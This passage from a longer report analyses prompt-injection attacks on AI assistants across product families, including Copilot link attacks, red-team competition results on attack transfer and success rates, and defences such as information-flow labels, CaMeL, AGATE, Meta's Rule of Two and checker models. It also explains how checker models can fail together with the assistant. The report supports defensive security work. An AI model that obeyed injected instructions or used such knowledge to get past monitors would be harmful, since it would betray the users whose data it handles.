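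Reprompt is better evidence of a repeated mistake. It also got instructions into Copilot through a link, and Microsoft had fixed it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the same technique worked in the business version, which should have had stronger protection. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, another Copilot leak that used malicious links, which Varonis disclosed in August 2026.

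## One model's weakness and one model's repair reach every product

Text that fools the model in one product may also fool it in another, because the same model reads the text in both. Separating the products' data keeps hostile text from passing between them but doesn't remove this risk. Engineers call it correlated failure when several defences fail together because of a common cause. A shared model can be such a cause for every product that relies on it to recognise hostile text.

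### What correlation changes

Suppose a hostile text has a 1% chance of fooling the model in each of five products. The table compares two extremes.

| | Products fail independently | Products always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fooling at least one | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance of fooling all five | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Average number fooled | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Sharing a model makes it far more likely that every product fails at once, but it lowers the chance that any product fails at all. An attacker who wants one person's budget needs only one weak product, and five different models would give five chances to find one. A shared model is better for an attacker who wants one text to work on as many products and people as possible.

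Sharing a model has no such advantage when one system checks another's work. If an assistant and a checker each miss 1% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the checker is a copy of the assistant's model and misses the same attacks, it adds no protection, and one attack in 100 still gets through.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The usual argument against relying on one system comes from research on hiring and lending. It borrows the term "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of a single variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. This can happen without any disaster. Suppose two firms each hire one person. If both use the same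 algorithm, an excellent candidate it underrates gets neither job. If they use separate, slightly less accurate rankings, one firm may notice the candidate the other missed.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data made the failures coincide more. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

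Only part of this applies to security. The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem arises because firms choose from the same pool of candidates. An email program and a calendar don't compete in this way, so the theorem doesn't prove that a product family would be safer with several models. Bommasani and colleagues' work is more relevant because it suggests that shared parts can produce shared mistakes, though the extent has to be measured. Neither paper includes an attacker. Mistakes in hiring happen by accident, but an attacker looks for mistakes and reuses them, so a weakness common to many products is worth more effort to find.

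### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has used two large competitions to measure how far attacks transfer, with support from AI companies and government institutes. Participants competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents misbehave in simulated workplaces and homes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the earlier competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports those of the later one.

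| | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 (about 3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Type of attack | By the user or through outside content | Through outside content only |
| What counted as success | Breaking one of the agent's rules | Usually a harmful action that the agent's answer also concealed |

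In the first competition, attacks through outside content worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks by the user. (These rates are higher than the 3.4% because they count sessions instead of attempts.) Models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, which the paper describes as a risk of correlated failures.

For a product family, transfer between tasks matters more than transfer between companies' models, and the evidence for transfer between tasks is fairly strong. One attack template from the first competition worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with little changed except the harmful request. In the second competition, 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

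Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company that protects its main assistant with a strong model but runs a minor feature on an older or cheaper one should expect attacks that succeed on the main assistant to often work on the minor feature too.

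The competition's design may explain some of this transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, and the reruns used only attacks that had already succeeded at least once. Participants also saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. An attacker who sends an email usually knows neither, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

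A shared model also does not fail the same way in every product. The attack techniques that worked best on coding agents were mostly different from those that worked best on agents that call tools or operate a screen. VentureBeat reports an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Real products probably fall between the two columns of the first table.

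### Current attack success rates

Anthropic has published the lowest attack success rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report released with the model in September, gives results for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected because they transferred well between models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

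OpenAI updated its figures for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, one of the model's three versions, and attacks typed by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time. In September, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model.

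Gemini's resistance to attacks is harder to judge. In its April 2026 account of Workspace's defences, Google reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no rate. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its November 2026 benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Google's newer model has resisted a good deal of testing, but PromptArmor has a commercial reason to present its benchmark as the hardest.

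The companies tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 with different attacks, so their figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is 38 times as easy to fool. Anthropic used a fixed collection of attacks, and it reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, because participants tailor their attacks to the models they target. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it trained to find new attacks. The attacker's task also differs between tests. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a Google method in which an attack must extract private information from many different conversations that the attacker has never seen, which is much harder than the task in Gray Swan's competitions.

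Protections also differ, even within one benchmark. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard classifiers but without defences specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

An article may use "attack success rate" for either of two figures that VentureBeat distinguishes: the share of all attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure can be several times the first.

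A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic used Gray Swan's data to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Very low rates are also imprecise because they are based on few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's 0.1%, for example, comes from five successes in 7,124 runs (0.07% before rounding), so the true rate on this test could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

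### What a low rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the total is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A rate that sounds negligible for one email can therefore be serious for a company whose assistants read thousands of outside messages a day.

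The formula can be badly wrong when attempts depend on one another, as real attempts often do. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks on that model after different numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap most likely exists because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in ten scenarios and never in another 90, the average success rate is 1%. The formula applied to that average predicts that 100 attempts on each scenario would breach about 63 of them, but the attacker would actually breach only about ten. Whenever scenarios differ in this way, the formula applied to the average overstates how many are eventually breached.

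In a product family, the ten weak scenarios might all belong to one product. The average across products would then look excellent, even though an attacker who had identified the weak product would succeed almost every time.

Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models rose more steeply at certain points, possibly because participants had found a working method and started reusing it. Outside a competition, repeated failures may alert the company, which can block the sender or repair the weakness before the hundredth attempt.

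Anthropic points out that an attacker can send a single email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If the email has a 1% chance of working on the shared model, and works either everywhere or nowhere, the attacker has a 99% chance of compromising no agents and a 1% chance of compromising all thousand. If each email were instead an independent attempt, about ten agents would be compromised nearly every time. The average is ten in both cases, but a company may be able to deal with ten compromised accounts and be overwhelmed by a thousand. In practice, the inboxes contain different mail and models respond with some randomness, so the outcome would be less extreme.

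### One repair for every product

A repair to a shared model can reach every product built on it, just as a weakness can. Google DeepMind (2025) described how it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injected instructions, a process it calls model hardening. An automated system generated attacks aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios. The researchers then trained Gemini on those scenarios to ignore the injected instructions and carry out the user's request. They report fewer successful attacks and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

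The improvement was large but incomplete. In one email scenario, an automated attack that kept refining its most promising attempts succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Google added other defences around the model and never presented training as sufficient.

Gemini continued to improve. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The real improvement is probably smaller, because participants had written some of the attacks specifically for 2.5 Pro, while 3 Pro wasn't in the competition.

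By April 2026, Google had made hardening part of its continuous search for new attacks on Workspace and was collecting attacks from every source in one catalogue. Its teams reproduce each attack, assign someone to handle it, and use a model to generate variants. They train both Gemini and the separate classifiers on the results. For urgent cases, a central policy engine holds rules about links and about which tools an assistant may use in sequence, so engineers can block a new attack without waiting for retraining. An attack discovered in Gmail can therefore improve the protection of Docs before anyone tries it there.

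Using separate models would lose much of this benefit. Each product team would have to find attacks, create training data and check the result, and a small team might do it badly or not at all. A shared model can also protect entry points nobody has thought of, since a model that is better at ignoring planted instructions may ignore them in a calendar title as well as in an email.

Anthropic's results are the best evidence for how much this can achieve. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded with safeguards off, in tests published in May 2026. The rate for its successor, Opus 5, was zero across 129 scenarios. The Decoder describes the Opus 5 result as applying to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may explain part of it.

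Such differences between models can matter more than diversity. If five products used five different models that each failed 5% of the time, independently of one another, an attacker would have a 23% chance of fooling at least one. If all five used a model that fails 0.1% of the time, the chance would be at most 0.5%, no matter how much their failures overlapped. On present evidence, a company would usually do better to put one well-hardened model behind all its products than to mix in weaker ones for variety. The exception is a model that checks the assistant, because it is valuable for the checker to make different mistakes from the assistant.

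A more capable model does not automatically provide this protection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. The model's family and training mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

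### When the shared model changes

A faulty update also reaches every product, and McLean's result about updates is a reason to test again with each one. There is little public information about how companies do this testing.

Google has explained the most about testing across products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google continuously runs attacks that adapt to the model against past, current and future versions of Gemini. For Workspace, Google simulates attacks on many features in Gmail, Docs and other apps, with and without each new defence. This is close to what a shared model requires, because it tests the model inside the products. But Google hasn't published the results, a list of the features tested, or a rule that a new model must pass in every product before release. Its description also concerns Workspace, while the calendar attacks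 described earlier took effect in Google Home and other apps on a phone.

With each major release, Anthropic publishes separate security results for coding, tool use, computer use and browser use. These categories are broader than products, but they can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. For Fable 5.1, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use.

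New models don't necessarily improve on every test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. OpenAI makes a related point about its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Products built on the same model can also behave differently because their developers choose different settings. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't. A team that turns reasoning off to make a feature faster may therefore weaken the feature's defences without changing the model.

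Sometimes a product quietly switches to another model. Anthropic's classifiers pass certain requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in roughly half of the coding runs in the September test. The older model was as resistant as Fable 5.1 there, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs against four in 5,471. Anthropic knows this only because it required the test to include the switch, which earlier tests of its models had left out.

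## Controls that work across products

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, so companies also put controls on the connections between products. Some controls are fixed rules enforced by ordinary software. These can hold even when an attacker has fooled the model, but they block some work people want done. Other controls rely on a model's judgement, which is more flexible, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

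### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. The software around the model keeps the labels outside the model's context, so hostile text can't change them.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

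- integrity(x + y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex's inbox has an email from Priya with early sales figures and one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own.

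Before each tool call, FIDES can check that any action with real consequences is based on trusted data and that information goes only to people entitled to read it. It then allows or blocks the call, and some versions can ask the user instead.

These rules are too strict for a simple agent. Once it reads one outside email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks most useful actions. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern to avoid this. One model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planning model refers to the second model's results by name, such as "summary 1", without seeing what they contain.

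*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that Google DeepMind found in that design. Suppose the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. Text in the notes can make it return a different address, and the planning model will send Bob's document there.

DeepMind's CaMeL system tracks where each value came from. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and a special interpreter runs it one step at a time. An address taken from an email keeps a tag showing its source. If that address isn't already trusted under the user's policies, the interpreter can prompt for approval before sending anything.

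"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" reports that its approach, CaMeL, "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and attacks for testing agents. It also reports that prompt injection isn't fully solved, partly because people have to write and update the policies.

### An email that can't choose a recipient

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to Tom. The email mentions another address for correspondence. An assistant built like FIDES would take these steps:

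1. The software labels Nadia's request trusted and the body of the email untrusted.
2. It stores the body under a name, and the planning model sees only the name.
3. The quarantined model writes a summary. The software stores this under another name and labels it untrusted too.
4. The planning model asks to send the stored summary to Tom.
5. The software checks the call. The decision to send and the choice of Tom both come from Nadia's request, so they are trusted. The rule allows untrusted text in the body of a message, so the summary goes out.

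The address in the email can't replace Tom's, because the rule requires a trusted recipient. Tom didn't receive the original email, so a strict rule about who may read its contents would still block the message to him. Costa and colleagues describe a looser version that treats such sharing as intentional if it follows from a trusted request.

Suppose Nadia asks the assistant to write to whichever contact the supplier's email names. The recipient has to come from the email, so the software must refuse or ask her, even though her request is reasonable. The label also doesn't make the summary accurate. Costa and colleagues point out that text in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

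### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals across a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. The table shows their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

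| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

In the reported results, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both run under the same checks. Its completion rate with those checks is 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent.

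About 24 of those 34 points are lost even with every check switched off, so the extra machinery causes that part of the loss. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored items or made unnecessary calls. A better model recovers some of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a later OpenAI model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Today's models would probably do even better.

Some of the loss would remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule is meant to prevent. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. FIDES can sometimes handle such a task by limiting the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, which leaves an attacker little room to pass instructions to the agent.

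The zero in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. In a real product, someone would have to label fields without knowing where attacks will come from. The attacks also had fixed wording, but this matters less for FIDES than for a filter, since the label checks don't depend on wording. A rewritten email would still be labelled untrusted, so the attacker would need to find a wrong label or a harmful action that the rules allow.

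FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for an agent. It controls where data goes, but not what people can infer from the agent's behaviour. For example, if an assistant books a room only if it finds a budget approval in a confidential email, anyone who can see the booking can infer that the budget was approved.

AgentDojo's tasks are also short. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a computer screen, reports that the average AgentDojo plan needs only 4.9 tool calls. It also reports that real computer tasks are substantially harder, so AgentDojo's completion rates may overstate how often an assistant that works across many products would complete its tasks.

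### Recognising copied text

FIDES and CaMeL need software that tracks data from one step to the next. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can be added to existing agent software without changing its code. The system is designed for attacks in which every step looks ordinary, such as reading a file and then updating a setting that outsiders can see.

AGATE checks each tool call before it runs. First, it looks for authorization in the company's settings or a genuine approval by the user. A statement in a document that the user has approved something doesn't count. An approval covers only the exact details the user saw, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE then compares the outgoing data with fragments of text the agent has read, and it can block the call if confidential text is about to cross a protected boundary.

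AGATE recognises data by its wording, so it can fail to track data that has been reworded. In one test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked an agent's request, then allowed a new request to delete mail after the agent changed the details. Translating the data can also cause AGATE to miss it. FIDES wouldn't have this problem, because a translated email would keep its label.

The comparison also interferes with normal work. AGATE blocked at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-handling scenarios. Five of the eight blocked actions were legitimate reuse of text the agent had read, and two were false matches between file names. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the tasks the agent still completed.

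It is also hard to tell how many attacks AGATE stops. The paper's 153 "attack-chain records" include refusals and many runs without AGATE, so they aren't a count of blocked attacks. The closest thing to a comparison covers 12 business scenarios. The agent made the targeted call in all 12 on a platform where AGATE could only record problems, but in only two on a platform where AGATE could block calls. Those two were the mailbox case and a legitimate message. This is encouraging, but the platforms differed in other ways, so AGATE may not explain the whole difference.

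### Labels lost between products

A label protects data only if the next product reads the label. Many assistants connect to tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft has proposed carrying labels in a part of MCP messages that older software can ignore, so that old and new products can work together. But a product that ignores the labels can't enforce them or pass them on.

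Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a mail connector, every stranger's email would be treated as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted. That would be safer, but it would block more work until developers had labelled all their tools.

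Labels can also be wrong from the start. Microsoft and GitHub added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which now marks content from private repositories as trusted and content from public ones as untrusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a private repository, the server marks that text as trusted.

Adding labels to a whole product family would take a lot of work. With Microsoft's experimental gateway for existing MCP servers, a developer must define each tool's output, write code that passes labels through it and choose a policy. Microsoft also describes a simpler method, which treats all results from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted and all results from tools that require a login as private. This is somewhat less precise, but developers don't have to write rules for every tool.

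### Limits on combinations of powers

A company can also restrict what an assistant may do in one session, without tracking individual pieces of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit of two of these three properties per session:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

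An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions that cause harm without sending data out, such as deleting files.

Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. Developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to check drafts to untrusted recipients. Each restriction makes the assistant safer but less useful.

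An agent's powers can also change partway through a task. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. In the meeting example, the assistant could look up the guest's company first and then read the budget, but it couldn't go back to the web to check a price it found there.

Meta acknowledges that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. In a product family, the rule also has to apply to the combined powers of all the connected products. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, but if outside text has altered the assistant's saved memory, the new session begins with untrusted input.

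Rules about tool sequences are more specific. The software checks which tools the assistant has already used and decides whether it may use another. Google's central policy engine for Workspace has such rules.

The calendar attack on Gemini avoided a similar restriction by delaying its action until the user's next reply. A rule that covered earlier turns would have been harder to avoid, but it would interfere with more legitimate requests. If a user asked about tomorrow's meetings and then asked to turn on the heating, a sequence rule would detect only that a calendar was used before a household device, whereas labels could show that the second request came from the user.

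Another option is to remove the tools a task doesn't need before the work starts. Costa and colleagues tested a version in which a model chooses which tools to keep, and it reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. This approach can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task.

### Separate contexts in the browser

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another site's data. An agent that works on several sites for a user can undo this protection by carrying data between them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google tries to restore the protection.

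For each task, Chrome's design has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The agent can pass data only to sites on the second list. A separate check, which receives no web content that could mislead it, decides which sites are relevant to the user's task. If an advertisement on a shopping page comes from an unrelated site, the model never receives it.

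Chrome also has a User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that can veto the agent's actions. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so hostile text on the page can't reach it directly. It may still approve an action that fits the user's goal but has a wrong detail, such as a hotel in the wrong city.

These barriers can also stop the agent from finishing a task if Chrome classifies a site the user needs as irrelevant. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may act, and planned to adjust the checks after seeing how people used it. Parker gives no attack success rates, so it is unclear how much protection the first version added.

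Google's repair of GeminiJack and the ChatGPT design that Wang and colleagues sketch use similar forms of separation. In these cases, separation works best when the products have little reason to share data.

### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask the user before it does something risky. Chrome asks before its agent opens sites on a fixed list, such as banking or medical sites, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. It is also meant to ask before purchases and messages, but this may depend on the agent or another model recognising that the action is sensitive.

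The main problem with requiring human approval is that people get used to saying yes. Microsoft says that constant approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the independence that makes agents useful. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design," the paper that introduced CaMeL, makes the same point about user fatigue.

Microsoft proposes using labels so that the software asks the user only when an action would break a rule, and shows where the untrusted text came from or who would gain access to the data. In Marco's case, the software could ask whether Alex wants Marco to see Priya's sales figures, which is much easier to judge than whether Alex wants to send an email.

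The experimental release doesn't go that far. Its approval prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the problem, and Microsoft calls its approvals "coarse". Developers can also choose whether to block an action that breaks a rule or only ask a person to approve it. If they choose approval, the strict guarantee depends on someone who may be tired or in a hurry.

### Limits on links and images

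Google blocks some ways for data to leak by not displaying external images in Gemini's answers and by removing links that its Safe Browsing service considers suspicious. Google says in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) that the image restriction makes EchoLeak's image method "not applicable to Gemini".

"Gemini" there means the assistant in Workspace and the Gemini app. The GeminiJack attack sent data out of Gemini Enterprise in an image URL, so a protection in one Google product may not exist in another.

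Chrome's agent may open a web address that the model wrote itself only if the address is already known and public. This rule is stricter than an allowlist of sites, such as the one in Copilot. An address containing a line from a private budget would fail Chrome's check even if it belonged to a reputable site, but an allowlist that included the site would let it through.

The broadest restriction is OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also limits or turns off images in answers, live connectors, file downloads and Agent Mode. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June.

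ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the model from following hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file. OpenAI also warns that data could still leave through enabled apps or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Administrators can choose which apps and actions stay available, so the protection depends partly on their choices. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users.

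### How much of a product family each control covers

In Workspace, Google combines confirmation and the limits on links and images with classifiers that screen emails and files. It also adds reminders to the context that Gemini should keep to the user's task.

Microsoft uses a similar mixture of detection tools, data governance, user consent and fixed blocks on known ways of taking data out (Microsoft, 2025). Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot also works with sensitivity labels, which companies put on confidential documents. These labels can follow a document between Microsoft's office products, but they show how confidential it is, not whether someone outside the company wrote it. They could help keep a budget from leaving the company, but they wouldn't stop an outside email from steering Copilot.

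| Company | Control | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Classifiers, confirmation, limits on links and images | Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Google | Central policy engine | Workspace |
| Google | Site lists and User Alignment Critic | Chrome |
| Microsoft | Injection classifiers and sensitivity labels | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Microsoft | FIDES labels | Experimental versions of Agent Framework and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool |
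| OpenAI | Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | "Elevated Risk" labels | ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex |

None of the controls in the table covers a whole product family. OpenAI's risk labels appear in three of its main products, but they only warn the user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) does recommend that companies review each of an agent's capabilities both alone and together with the others.

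Anthropic also puts safeguards around its models, including some specific to prompt injection. But each of its published results covers only one kind of work, and none measures the effect of a control on data passing from one kind to another.

Classifiers are among the easiest controls to deploy across a family of products, because they need only text to examine and can run in front of any product. They are also the most exposed to attackers who keep adjusting their wording. Microsoft's classifiers, for example, missed both EchoLeak and ReLeak. Google tests its retrained classifiers on held-out examples, but these are variants of known attacks, so the tests don't measure how a classifier will perform against someone who has studied it and is looking for a new attack.

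## Who is responsible for flaws between products

A common explanation for why protection stops at the edge of a product is that different teams secure the mail service, the search engine and the assistant, so nobody is responsible for a path that runs through all three. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies announce repairs without saying which team should have prevented the flaw. The closest evidence comes from studies of faults in Windows and from a US government inquiry into a breach that involved no AI.

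### Team structure and software faults

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued in "How Do Committees Invent?" that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. Two parts of a system can work together only if their designers agree on how to connect them, so the connections between parts follow the conversations between people. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to one compiler, which ran in five phases, and three people to another, which ran in three.

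Conway supported his idea with examples but didn't test it. By his own account, the Harvard Business Review rejected the article because he hadn't proved his thesis. An AI assistant also breaks his assumption that the designers of connected parts have talked to each other, since it can connect a calendar to a window motor through its context even if their designers never spoke.

Forty years later, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested a related idea on Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure On Software Quality* (2008). They gave each of about 3,400 program files eight scores based on who had worked on it. The scores included how many engineers had changed the file, how many of them had since left Microsoft, and how many parts of the company had each made more than 10% of the changes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files and used it to predict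 which of the rest were prone to failure after release. They repeated this with many random splits.

A model based on who had worked on each file predicted failures better than models based on the code itself. When it flagged a file as failure-prone, it was right 86.2% of the time, and it found 84.0% of the failure-prone files. The corresponding figures were 78.6% and 79.9% for a model based on how much the code had changed, and 79.3% and 66.0% for one based on the code's complexity.

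This doesn't prove that the organisation caused the failures, because a difficult component may both attract more engineers and fail more often. The eight scores were also used together, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from boundaries between teams.

The study scored each file separately, which is a bigger problem for the claim about product families. A path from email to Bing can run through products that each have one clear owner, and every file on it could score well.

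Physical distance between engineers seems to have little effect on the reliability of their software. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Windows Vista components built by teams in several places with components built in one place, and found a negligible difference in failures.

"Don't Touch My Code!", a 2011 study by most of the same researchers, examined code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. The researchers defined a minor contributor to a component as an engineer who had made less than 5% of its changes. Components with more minor contributors had more failures, even after the researchers allowed for size and complexity. Components where one engineer had made a large share of the changes tended to have fewer. The pattern was strong for failures found before release but weak for those found after the release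 of Windows 7. A later replication on open-source projects found only a weak relationship, so the result may depend on how a company like Microsoft works.

An engineer who adds an AI connector to a mail service is like a minor contributor, because they change something that other people understand better. But this is an analogy, and the studies counted faults of every kind, most of them unrelated to security. In 2010, Thomas Zimmermann, Nagappan and Laurie Williams studied security vulnerabilities in Vista and found that these correlated only weakly with measures of this type, including organisational ones. Their predictions had few false alarms but missed most of the vulnerable files.

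### The consumer key that opened business mail

A well-documented case of a security check that no team carried out is the theft of email from Microsoft's customers in 2023. Hackers working for the Chinese government broke into accounts at 22 organisations, including some US federal agencies, according to TechTarget. They had stolen a signing key, a secret number Microsoft uses to sign the digital tokens that prove who a user is. They could use it to forge a token for anyone whose mail they wanted to read.

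The stolen key should have been useless for this. Lawfare points out that it should have expired in March 2021, and that it should have been valid only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's business mail accepted it anyway. Microsoft explained how this happened in September 2023:

1. Microsoft used different keys for consumer and business accounts. In September 2018 it began to publish the details of both in one place, so that developers could build applications for both kinds of customer.
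2. After that, an application had to make two checks. It had to confirm that the signature was genuine, and that the key was valid for that kind of account. Microsoft described the second check in its documentation, but the code library it gave developers made only the first.
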